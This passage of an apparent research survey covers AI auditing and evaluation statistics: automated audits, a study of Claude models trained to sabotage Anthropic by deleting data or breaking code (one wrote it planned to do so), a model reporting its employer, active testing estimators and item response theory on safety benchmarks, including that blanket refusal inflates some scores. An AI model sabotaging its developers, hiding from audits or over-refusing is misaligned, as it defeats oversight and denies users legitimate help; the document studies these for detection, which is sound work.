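Researchers often use one model as both auditor and judge. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, and *Alignment Forecasting* used GPT-5.5. If that model does not recognise a behaviour as harmful, it is unlikely to try to provoke it or to penalise it. A detailed rubric helps with failures that people can describe in advance. The rubric for harmful requests in *Automated Researchers*, for example, gives 1 for a clear refusal, 5 to 7 for meaningful partial help and 8 to 10 for concrete, usable help. Using models from several companies, as Anthropic did for version 2.0, should reduce the problem further, though models trained on similar text may well share some blind spots.

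Anthropic's other reply is that people should read the transcripts, and it has tested how much this matters. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri on these and on two harmless versions, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Bowman then had two hours to work out which models were which, and got all five right.

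The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the program lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. For example, if five transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.02, too small a difference to notice. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

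The harmless versions made the task harder, because they misbehaved in scattered ways more often than Anthropic's released models do. Comparing average scores with those of the released Sonnet 4.5 would have exposed all three saboteurs. The task was easier in another way, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One of them, asked to complete a sentence beginning "The next time I'm deployed", wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic, though neither the auditor nor Bowman found that during the trial. It is harder to say how much a clean audit proves about a model that does try to hide.

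### New questions from earlier answers

Petri mostly tests for bad conduct. Similar agents can look for wrong or inconsistent answers, where a question often has a checkable solution. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown et al., 2025) starts from an existing dataset in a field such as legal reasoning, forecasting or online harassment. An evaluator agent studies the target's answers, looks for a possible weakness and writes new questions to probe it. The agent again uses its own judgement to choose the next test, guided by the answers so far. The researchers found that leading models of the time were inconsistent under this questioning. People who checked the new questions found them valid, and many were also difficult for other models, which suggests that the agent had found weaknesses that were not specific to one model.

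*ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a more explicit rule, Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from board game programs. The search arranges test cases in a tree, with each new case based on an earlier one. In its usual form, the method moves down the tree by choosing the branch with the best combination of past success and few visits at each fork, much like Red-Bandit's upper confidence bound. It then adds a new test there and uses the result to update the branches above it, which changes the choices in the next round. ProbeLLM splits its budget between two levels of search, one for finding new areas of failure and one for exploring around known failures.

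The program accepts only questions whose answers it can verify, and it uses tools to help write and check them. This guards against faulty tests, which a search for failures tends to collect. The program then groups similar failures and describes what each group has in common. Twenty wrong answers caused by one misunderstanding therefore count as a single failure mode, which is also more useful to a developer. The researchers report that this approach gave a broader and more detailed picture of models' weaknesses than static benchmarks or earlier automatic methods.

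### From a discovery to a rate

Once a search has found a worrying behaviour, researchers can use Bloom to measure how often it occurs. Bloom is another open-source tool from Anthropic and is now part of the Petri family. It takes a description of one behaviour and generates scenarios designed to bring it out. An auditor plays through each scenario with the target, and a judge scores how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Meridian Labs recommends Bloom over ordinary Petri for measuring a single behaviour reproducibly.

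Suppose a Petri audit finds one case of a model reporting its employer to the authorities. A researcher could describe that behaviour to Bloom and run 100 scenarios. If 12 of them score 7 or more, the elicitation rate is 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 18%, assuming the scenarios are independent. Running the same suite on a second model gives a fairer comparison than two open-ended audits, although the conversations can still diverge after the first message.

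Bloom wrote all of these scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so the rate among real users could be far lower than 12%.

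## Active testing: estimating a failure rate from chosen test cases

To estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, testers need a pool of test cases that represents that use, such as a month of customer requests. If labels are expensive, for instance because a doctor has to check every answer, testers can afford to label only a small part of the pool. Active testing uses a surrogate model to choose which cases to label, then corrects the estimate for how it chose them.

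### Why a chosen sample misleads

Suppose a surrogate flags 100 of the 1,000 test cases in a pool as risky. Half of the flagged cases fail, as do 1% of the other 900. The pool therefore contains 50 + 9 = 59 failures, and the true failure rate is 5.9%.

A tester who labels 50 cases from each group can expect 25 failures among the flagged cases and 0.5 among the others. The raw failure rate is 25.5%, more than four times the true one, because flagged cases make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the pool. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the pool corrects this:

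0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%

Statisticians call this stratified sampling and call the groups strata. The surrogate only sorts cases into groups, while the failure rates come from the labels. If the surrogate flags the wrong cases, the estimate becomes less precise but is still right on average.

### Sampling in proportion to expected loss

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) gives each test case its own chance of being selected. The loss is a number that measures how bad a response is, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

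At each step, the surrogate predicts the loss of every unlabelled case. The program then draws one case at random, with probability proportional to its predicted loss, and someone labels it. The surrogate can learn from the new label before the next draw.

To correct for the unequal chances, Kossen and colleagues use the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021). It is a weighted average of the losses:

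estimate = (1/*M*) × Σ *v*ₘℓₘ

*v*ₘ = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1]

*N* is the size of the pool and *M* is the number of labels. The *m*-th case drawn has loss ℓₘ and weight *v*ₘ, and *q*ₘ is its probability of being drawn at that step.

The product (*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ is the ratio of this chance to the chance under simple random choice. Just before the *m*-th draw, *N* − *m* + 1 cases remain, so random choice would give each a chance of 1/(*N* − *m* + 1). If a case was ten times as likely to be drawn as under random choice, the product is 10 and the case counts for roughly a tenth as much. With random choice, every weight is exactly 1.

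The fraction (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) accounts for the fact that no case is drawn twice. It weakens the correction as the sample approaches the whole pool, where no correction is needed. The estimator is called "levelled" because the part in square brackets averages zero, which makes the average weight 1 at every draw. A simpler version of the estimator gave too much weight to early draws.

In the example, the expected losses add up to 59, so a flagged case has a 0.5/59 chance of being drawn first, 8.5 times its chance under random choice. Any other case has a 0.01/59 chance, about a sixth of its chance under random choice. With a budget of 100 labels, the first draw has a weight of 0.21 if it is a flagged case and 5.4 if it is any other case.

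Farquhar and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased as long as every remaining case has some chance of being drawn, whatever those chances are. If the program drew only flagged cases, the estimate would average 5.0%, because it would leave out the nine failures among the other 900. Reweighting therefore cannot turn the results of a purely greedy search, such as Bayesian red teaming, into a failure rate. As an easy fix, Farquhar and colleagues suggest following the search rule most of the time and drawing at random otherwise.

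If the surrogate were perfect, sampling in proportion to loss would give the pool's exact average loss from a single label. A case with twice the loss would be drawn twice as often and count half as much, so every draw would give the same weighted result, equal to that average. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this by giving the program the true losses, which no real tester can do.

In tests on image classifiers with real surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets, and about half as many on one with 100 categories. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. In one experiment, using the classifier as its own surrogate was worse than random sampling, because the surrogate then made the same confident mistakes as the classifier. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate there because it made different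 mistakes.

Active learning methods, which choose training examples, do not carry over directly to testing. They tend to avoid inputs whose outcome is largely random, because more labels there improve the model little. A tester can't skip such inputs, because if a prompt makes the target fail half the time, those failures count toward the failure rate.

### Choosing the chances when results are pass or fail

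Before a case is labelled, the surrogate gives only a probability, *p*, that it will fail. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance of choosing each case should then be proportional to the square root of its expected squared loss. When the loss is 0 or 1, squaring doesn't change it, so the expected squared loss is *p* and the chance should be proportional to √*p* instead of *p*.

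The difference is large in the example. If the pool is much bigger but has the same proportions, so that 100 draws hardly deplete it, simple random sampling gives a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate) of 2.4 percentage points. Sampling in proportion to *p* also gives 2.4 points, so choosing cases this way gains nothing. About 85 of the 100 labels go to flagged cases, and a failure among the unflagged cases counts 50 times as much as a flagged one. Roughly one in seven of these 100-case samples contains an unflagged failure, which adds 5.9 points to the estimate. Sampling in proportion to √*p* splits the labels about 44 to 56 between flagged and unflagged cases and reduces the standard error to 1.5 points.

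### Estimating from the surrogate's own predictions

A tester can avoid these large weights by estimating the rate from the surrogate itself. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes a method that uses the labels to improve the surrogate and then averages the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool. The program can choose test cases greedily because the estimate no longer depends on how likely each one was to be selected.

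However, the surrogate's errors go directly into the estimate. If the surrogate in the example predicted that 3% of the unflagged cases fail, the estimate would be 7.7% every time, so its stability would not be evidence of accuracy. Berrada and colleagues compared this approach with LURE using surrogates that did not learn during the test, so new labels could not change this approach's estimate. It did well on one hate speech dataset but clearly worse than LURE elsewhere. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that it can have the lowest error when there are very few labels.

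They propose a compromise in which a cheap predictor, such as an automatic judge, labels the whole pool and people label the chosen cases. The judge's labels show whether the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose that, after weighting, people count 9% of the sample as failures and the judge counts 12%, but the judge counts only 8% of the whole pool. The sample probably contains too many failures, so the method lowers the estimate:

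9% − λ × (12% − 8%)

Here λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. The estimate is 5% if λ is 1 and 7% if λ is 0.5. If λ is fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is always too strict, because the judge's bias affects both of its percentages and cancels on average.

On four numerical datasets and two sets of images, this correction nearly always gave lower errors than random sampling, LURE or the surrogate's own predictions. LURE alone did worse than random sampling on the images, probably because its surrogate predicted the losses badly. The experiments did not include language models.

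### A small model guiding tests of a large one

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a language model. Berrada and colleagues put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left it unchanged. They tested versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on four text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

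Active testing reduced error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, over budgets of up to 400 labels. A 7B surrogate worked well even for the 70B target, and so did a 4B model from another family. Active testing still worked well when the program chose test cases from the surrogate's uncertainty alone, so that the target had to answer only the chosen cases instead of the whole pool. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, active testing beat random sampling in most set-ups, but not when the target was the 70B model with examples in its prompt.

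A tester normally runs active testing only once and cannot see how far the estimate is from the true value. Berrada and colleagues estimate this error with a bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the weighted results already collected and measures how much their average varies. Their approximate 95% intervals for the method's squared error were right 88% of the time, rising to about 94% in most runs after 100 labels. The 88% does not measure how often an interval around the failure rate would be right. The bootstrap also treats the draws as independent, which they are not. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derive intervals for the average loss itself that are valid in large samples.

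The clearest failure came on the SST-2 film reviews, when the 70B model was both surrogate and target. Berrada and colleagues found that 67% of the 136 reviews with the highest target losses had the wrong label. The problem disappeared once they removed these reviews. It probably arose because a capable surrogate predicts almost no loss on an easy review, so the review is rarely drawn. If it is drawn and its label is wrong, it produces a large loss with a large weight. The problem did not occur with the 7B surrogate on the same task.

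LURE corrects for how the test cases were chosen, but not for errors in their labels. In the 5.9% example, a judge that wrongly fails 1% of good responses would raise the measured rate to 6.8%, even if the judge labelled the entire pool.

### Why longer answers caused trouble

In a classification task, the model's uncertainty can be calculated from the probabilities of a few fixed answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried to extend LURE to written answers by averaging the surrogate's uncertainty over every token (a word or piece of a word). This method was no better than random sampling on any of their four benchmarks.

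They give two reasons why this signal is poor. Averaging over tokens mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it, so a model can score as uncertain even when it puts most of its probability on one answer. Current models are also overconfident, so most scores fall in a narrow range.

Semantic entropy solves the phrasing problem. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the program groups answers that mean the same thing. If the groups hold shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on of the answers, the entropy is

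−Σ *s* ln *s*

It is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 1.61 if they split evenly among five.

LURE did no better than random sampling with this signal either. The remaining problem was the weights. If the surrogate is confident about a question but the target is not, the program rarely draws that question and gives it a large weight when it does. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that such mismatches were common, so a few results could dominate the estimate. They returned to grouping cases into strata, where all cases in a group have the same weight, so a misjudged question affects the estimate no more than the others in its group.

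### How many labels each group should get

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a budget among strata so that the estimate varies as little as possible:

labels for group *h* ∝ *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ

*N*ₕ is the size of the group, and *S*ₕ is the standard deviation of its results. For pass-or-fail results with failure rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when half the cases fail.

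In the example, the product is 100 × 0.5 = 50 for the flagged group and 900 × 0.0995 ≈ 90 for the other. A budget of 100 labels therefore splits into about 36 and 64. The standard error is

√(0.1² × 0.25/36 + 0.9² × 0.0099/64) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points, down from 2.4 with random sampling. Random sampling would need more than 250 labels to do as well.

The formula needs the standard deviations, which are unknown before labelling, so Liu, Liu and colleagues guess them from the surrogate. They put all questions with zero semantic entropy in one stratum and divide the rest into four equal strata. For each stratum they calculate *c*, the average share of a question's ten answers that have the most common meaning, and allocate labels in proportion to *N*ₕ × (√(*c*(1 − *c*)) + 0.75).

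With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to reach the same precision, with an average of 22.9%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly sampled ones. The models wrote free text, but every question had a fixed answer that a program could extract, so the experiments do not show how well the method works for essays or advice.

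The added 0.75 makes this a cautious version of Neyman allocation. Since the square root is never more than 0.5, no stratum can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. In one comparison, the rule's squared error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's, compared with 91.4% when labels were allocated in proportion to stratum size. Some of that gap may be noise, because at one budget the rule beat the ideal Neyman allocation by five points, even though the ideal is by definition the best possible apart from rounding.

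Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, are more sceptical about unequal allocation. They used existing human judgements, including judgements of whether the answers of 19 question-answering systems were supported by the cited sources. Grouping answers by an automatic score clearly improved the estimates. For more than half of the 19 systems, sampling without the groups had over twice the squared error.

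Assigning more labels to groups where the automatic scores implied more uncertainty was riskier. Compared with labelling in proportion to group size, it reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scorer was almost certain that the answers in its top group were supported, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five. People found only 77% of those answers supported. The 0.75 in the other team's formula would have prevented such a deep cut. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as a starting point, which seems sensible unless there is evidence that the scorer's confidence can be trusted.

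Testers can also learn the standard deviations from labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a pilot of ten labels per stratum that decides where the rest go. A pilot this small can mislead. In the example, ten unflagged cases contain no failure about 90% of the time, which would suggest a standard deviation of zero and no need for further labels. The method therefore estimates each pilot failure rate as

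(failures + 0.5)/(labels + 1)

With no failures in ten, this gives 4.5% instead of zero. If five of the ten flagged cases fail, the remaining 80 labels split into about 16 and 64, for totals of 26 and 74. The standard error is still only 1.4 points, because moderate departures from the ideal split increase it only slightly. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps adjusting the allocation using Thompson sampling, the partly random rule from Zymet and colleagues' work.

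### When a judge is confident

Developers often need a decision, such as whether an update has made a model worse, more than an exact failure rate. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, label one prompt at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of a wrong decision below a chosen limit.

Neyman allocation can be a poor choice for this purpose. Suppose an automatic judge assigns a 99% probability that only the new version answers a prompt correctly. Neyman allocation rarely selects that prompt for labeling because the judge's prediction leaves little uncertainty. If a label did contradict the judge, its large weight would greatly lower the estimate. A test that limits wrong decisions has to allow for this possibility at every step, so it gathers evidence slowly even if no label contradicts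 the judge.

Zhou and colleagues instead keep each prompt's chance of being labelled at least proportional to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction. Their method needed fewer labels than the others they tried. Neyman allocation needed more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time, because a more confident judge leaves more prompts almost unchecked.

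### Turning questions into true-or-false statements

*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) keeps LURE but converts multiple-choice questions into true-or-false statements. For each question, the program finds the option the model considers second most likely and has another model turn it into a statement. The first model then says whether the statement is true or false. This makes its uncertainty comparable across questions with different options, and the program uses that uncertainty to choose which questions to label.

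On two medical datasets and one of school science questions, the best selection rule had about 40% less error than random sampling. Without the conversion, every rule tested on one of the medical datasets did worse than random sampling. Both teams therefore found that LURE fails if it directly uses a language model's uncertainty about its original answers.

The 40% figure is less reliable than the results of Liu, Liu and colleagues. It is an average over ten runs, compared with their 3,000, and it comes from the best of nine selection rules, only two of which beat random sampling overall. The explanation for why that rule did best is also doubtful. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that it draws fewer cases on which the model is deceptively confident, but their formula would make it draw more. The formula gives a score of 0.69 to an even split between true and false, and 1.20 to a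 split of 90% to 10%. If the program followed the formula, the rule may have worked because it checked confident answers more often.

### Measuring failures and finding them

The table shows what different ways of using 100 labels would achieve in the 5.9% example. The standard errors leave out the small gain in precision from drawing without replacement.

| Sample | Flagged cases | Other cases | Failures found, on average | Standard error |
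|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 10 | about 90 | 5.9 | 2.4 points |
| Strata, in proportion to size | 10 | 90 | 5.9 | 1.8 points |
| Strata, Neyman allocation | 36 | 64 | 18.6 | 1.4 points |
| Strata, equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 25.5 | 1.5 points |
| Flagged cases only | 100 | 0 | 50 | no estimate |

Labeling only flagged cases finds nearly three times as many failures as Neyman allocation, so it is the better choice for a tester who wants failures to repair. But those labels give no information about the other 900 cases, so the pool's failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Neyman allocation uses 64 labels on those 900 safer cases and usually finds at most one failure among them. Those labels are still useful, because the group is so large that a small error in its estimated failure rate has a large effect on the estimate for the whole pool.

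The two goals diverge further as the surrogate gets better at spotting failures. If 99% of the flagged cases failed, a search would benefit even more from using the whole budget on them. But Neyman allocation would give them only ten labels, because their results would be nearly as predictable as those of the safe group.

Adding some random draws to a search makes an unbiased estimate possible if the results are weighted correctly, but the estimate may be imprecise. In a much larger pool with the same proportions, a program that draws from the flagged cases 90% of the time and from the whole pool otherwise would find about 46 failures in 100 labels. The weighted estimate would have a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, which is larger than with simple random sampling. A tester who needs both a list of failures and a reliable failure rate may do better to split the budget between a search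 and a stratified sample.

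## Adaptive item selection on safety benchmarks

In active testing, a tester learns about a model from that model's own results. If dozens of other models have already been run on a benchmark, the tester can also use their results to find the questions that separate safer models from less safe ones. The tester may then need only a handful of those questions to rank a new model.

The method comes from adaptive exams for people, known as computerized adaptive testing. Zhuang and colleagues list medical diagnosis and two graduate admission tests, the GMAT and GRE, among its uses. The statistics behind it are called item response theory.

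### Difficulty, discrimination and ability

Item response theory gives every test-taker an ability, θ, and every item a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*. On a safety benchmark the test-taker is a language model, and a safe response takes the place of a correct answer. In the two-parameter version, a logistic curve links the three numbers:

P(safe) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty responds safely half the time. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply that rate rises with ability. If a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it responds safely 88% of the time when *a* is 2, but only 62% when *a* is 0.5.

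To find these values, researchers calibrate the benchmark by running many models on all of it and fitting the curves to the results. Ability has no natural unit, so they usually measure it relative to the calibration models. An ability of 0 is the average for those models, and 1.6 is 1.6 standard deviations above it.

Fisher information measures how much one response narrows down a model's ability:

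I(θ) = *a*²P(1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which also appears in Neyman allocation. It peaks at 0.25 when P is one half, so an item provides at most *a*²/4 of information. When the model's ability matches the item's difficulty, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides information of 1 and an item with a discrimination of 0.5 provides 0.0625, so sixteen of the weak items provide as much information as one strong item. A strong item that is three units too easy provides only about 0.01, because the model will almost certainly pass it.

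Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes 25 well-matched strong items or 400 weak ones.

### The loop in Fluid Benchmarking

Fluid Benchmarking, the method in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, is the general adaptive loop with item response theory as the surrogate and Fisher information as the acquisition function. The item values stay fixed during the test, and only the estimate of the model's ability changes, starting from 0. At each step, the program runs the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate, then re-estimates the ability from all responses so far. The test ends when the budget runs out or the estimate's standard error is small enough.

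The estimate is the most probable ability given the responses and a starting assumption that abilities follow a standard normal distribution. If the model responds safely to a first item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, the estimate rises to 0.52. If it then fails an item with a difficulty of 0.5 and the same discrimination, the estimate drops to 0.16. Over the two items, the standard error falls from 1 to about 0.59.

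The experiments in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* used questions about knowledge and reasoning, with item values estimated from 102 models' results. They measured the effects of scoring by ability and choosing the items separately. With ten items, ranking error fell by 9.9, of which 5.9 came from scoring by ability and 4.0 from choosing the items. Item choice mattered more than scoring for reducing noise between successive versions of a model in training. With 500 items, scoring by ability alone made this noise slightly worse, while adaptive item choice roughly halved it.

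Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 questions from one benchmark contained 0.75 on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. Strong models are often marked wrong on mislabelled questions, so these questions have low fitted discrimination and the program rarely picks them.

### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied this loop to six safety benchmarks, using results from 29 to 82 models on each. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shrank the most. It contains 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each of 314 risk categories taken from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Language models drafted the prompts and people revised them. A judge gives each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for help with the risky request. The main result is the share of responses that score 1, which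 ranged from 15% to 89% among the 22 models in the original test.

In each trial, Spagliardi and colleagues set ten models aside, calibrated the items on the remaining models, and ranked the ten using a small number of items. They compared this ranking with the full-benchmark ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows how many items the adaptive method needed to reach an average correlation of 0.90, and how well two other methods did with the same number. The fixed subset is their "marginal Fisher" version.

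| Benchmark | Models | All items | Items needed | Adaptive | Fixed subset | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic's red-team dialogues | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (quick screening) | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench (direct harmful requests) | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
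| SafetyBench (multiple choice) | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Wherever the adaptive method reached an agreement of 0.90, it used at least 80% fewer items than the full benchmark, and on AIR-Bench it used 99.9% fewer. The AIR-Bench reduction is so large partly because those models are easy to rank. A random sample of 38 prompts gave an agreement of 0.93, even though a sample that size measures a refusal rate with a standard error of up to eight points.

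On SafetyBench, random sampling reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method was still below 0.90 with 3,000. The problem must be the choice of items rather than the ability scoring, because random items scored by ability also reached 0.97. A fixed subset reached 0.91 when it had equal numbers of items from four difficulty levels and 0.82 when this was not required, so the most informative items were probably too narrow a sample of the benchmark. Each item's values also came from only 19 models.

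Spagliardi and colleagues expect adaptive selection to gain the most where discrimination varies a lot between items, because a few excellent items can then provide most of the information. AIR-Bench fits this pattern, but two other benchmarks do not. SimpleSafetyTests has the most uniform items of the six, yet adaptive selection clearly beat random choice there. HarmBench has more varied items, and adaptive selection gained nothing. With six benchmarks, the rule is only a rough guide.

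*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports the general pattern. It covers 192 models and eight benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, including HarmBench, choosing about ten items adaptively gave estimates of the full score with 18% to 34% less error than choosing ten at random. With 50 items, random sampling did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight.

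### Fixed subsets

An adaptive test gives each model its own items, but Spagliardi and colleagues also built subsets that every model can take. Their marginal Fisher method builds a subset by repeatedly adding the item that most reduces the total standard error across the calibration models. These subsets saved 80% to 99.8% of the items for the same agreement of 0.90. That range excludes HarmBench, where random choice did as well, and SafetyBench.

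A fixed subset loses accuracy mainly when it is very small, because some of its items are too easy or too hard for any particular model. On AIR-Bench, its agreement was 0.88 with six items, compared with 0.91 for the adaptive test, but with 38 items the fixed subset was slightly ahead. The exact reduction in test length is uncertain, because an earlier abstract by Spagliardi and colleagues gave reductions on AIR-Bench of 99.7% for the adaptive test and 99.0% for the fixed subset, or about 17 and 57 items instead of six and eleven.

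Fixed subsets don't need item response theory. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, pick questions that are strongly related to the total score but only weakly related to each other, then predict the total by regression. On benchmarks of general ability, with results from 30 earlier models, this method gave smaller prediction errors than fixed subsets based on item response theory.

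Both kinds of short test require calibration first. The AIR-Bench calibration used about 467,000 responses, and each later test saves about 5,700, so the method would reduce the total number of responses only after about 82 new models. Spagliardi and colleagues avoided most of this work because a public leaderboard had already published the responses. They recommend the method for benchmarks that will be used to test many models, and the full benchmark for a single evaluation.

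### Telling near-perfect models apart

The 67 models that handled more than 95% of Anthropic's red-team dialogues safely have estimated abilities between 1.19 and 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present this range as a way to distinguish among the safest models more finely than the percentages do.

Much of the separation comes from stretching the scale. A model that scores 99.9% fails one dialogue in 1,000 and a model that scores 95.7% fails 43, so the raw scores already distinguish them. Taking the logarithm of passes divided by failures would put them 3.8 units apart without any item response theory. Scores near the top of such a scale are also sensitive to small changes, since one more failure per 1,000 dialogues would lower the better model's score by 0.7.

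Ability estimates can distinguish two models that have the same raw score but fail different items. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, checked whether such differences are more than noise by splitting benchmarks into random halves and ranking the models on each. On a commonsense reasoning benchmark, the correlation between the two halves' rankings was 0.943 when models were ranked by accuracy and 0.981 when they were ranked by ability. The improvement was smaller on the other four benchmarks. A similar check on safety benchmarks would show whether the order among models with near-perfect scores is real.

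### One number for safety

The formula gives each model a single ability value on each benchmark, and the meaning of that value depends on the items. On WMDP, a wrong answer to a question about hazardous biology counts as safe, so a model that knows little biology has a high "safety ability".

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether one number could summarise their eight benchmarks. Among 134 models, a single factor explained 47% of the differences in ability, and three factors explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models with high ability on HarmBench tended to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its score on some safety benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind.

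The third factor is less certain. It rests on two benchmarks, the only two of the eight that a program scores by looking for set phrases, so it may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three.

A single benchmark can also mix several kinds of safety. Zeng and colleagues found, for example, that Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at refusing requests for medical advice than requests for advice on legal and government services. Six AIR-Bench items can cover at most six of the 314 categories, so the estimate depends on a model's behaviour in those six predicting its behaviour in the rest. Li and colleagues recommend content balancing, which makes a short test draw on every subject area but requires some additional items.

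Person-fit, a method from item response theory, partly checks this assumption. It flags a model whose pattern of passes and failures is improbable for its estimated ability, such as one that fails easy items and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried it on models instructed to be unusually cautious on part of HarmBench. It flagged at least 80% of them under every wording of the instructions, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When the instructions covered the whole test, it flagged only 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught most of those. But the person-fit check used 196 items, and a six-item test leaves hardly any pattern to examine.

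### Scales built from earlier models

Item values are based on how earlier models behaved, and a new model may fall outside the range of those models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* gives the example of questions that every calibration model got wrong. These questions all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot distinguish between them when evaluating a stronger model.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, studied adaptive item selection for measuring refusal of harmful requests. They calibrated 293 items on nine models, whose abilities ran from −0.76 to 1.05, and then tested five models from other families. The adaptive estimate differed from the estimate based on all the items by an average of 0.13 for the two models inside that range and 0.74 for the three above it. The largest gap was for Falcon-H1R-7B, whose adaptive estimate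 was 4.91, compared with 3.60 from all the items. To reduce such gaps, Wang and colleagues write new items near the new model's level and run them on the nine original models to place the items on the scale. Adding these items lowered Falcon's adaptive estimate to 3.12, close to the 3.28 from the full expanded set.

The change over time can be milder. Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones. At their strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. That error is tolerable for ranking, but calibrations can also go wrong without any change in the models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted HarmBench separately on two halves of their models, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other, because their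 high estimates were partly due to chance. Statistical priors that pull extreme values towards the middle raised the figure to 76%.

Regular recalibration helps with both problems, but it means running full benchmarks on new models, which uses up some of the saving.

### What a matching ranking leaves out

Spagliardi and colleagues count a short test as successful if it ranks models as the full benchmark does. With ten models, a rank correlation of 0.90 allows fairly large errors. If the safest model drops to fourth place and the others keep their order, the correlation is still 0.93. If every model swaps places with a neighbour, it is 0.94. This may be good enough for following progress during training, but a buyer choosing between the two safest models would want the full benchmark.

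Even if the short test matched the long one perfectly, it would only be as good as the long one. *AIR-Bench 2024* tests single messages, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises it for not discussing how its scores translate into risk in real use. Reproducing its ranking with six prompts doesn't address that criticism. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the safest model is safe enough to release.

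### The items that every model passes

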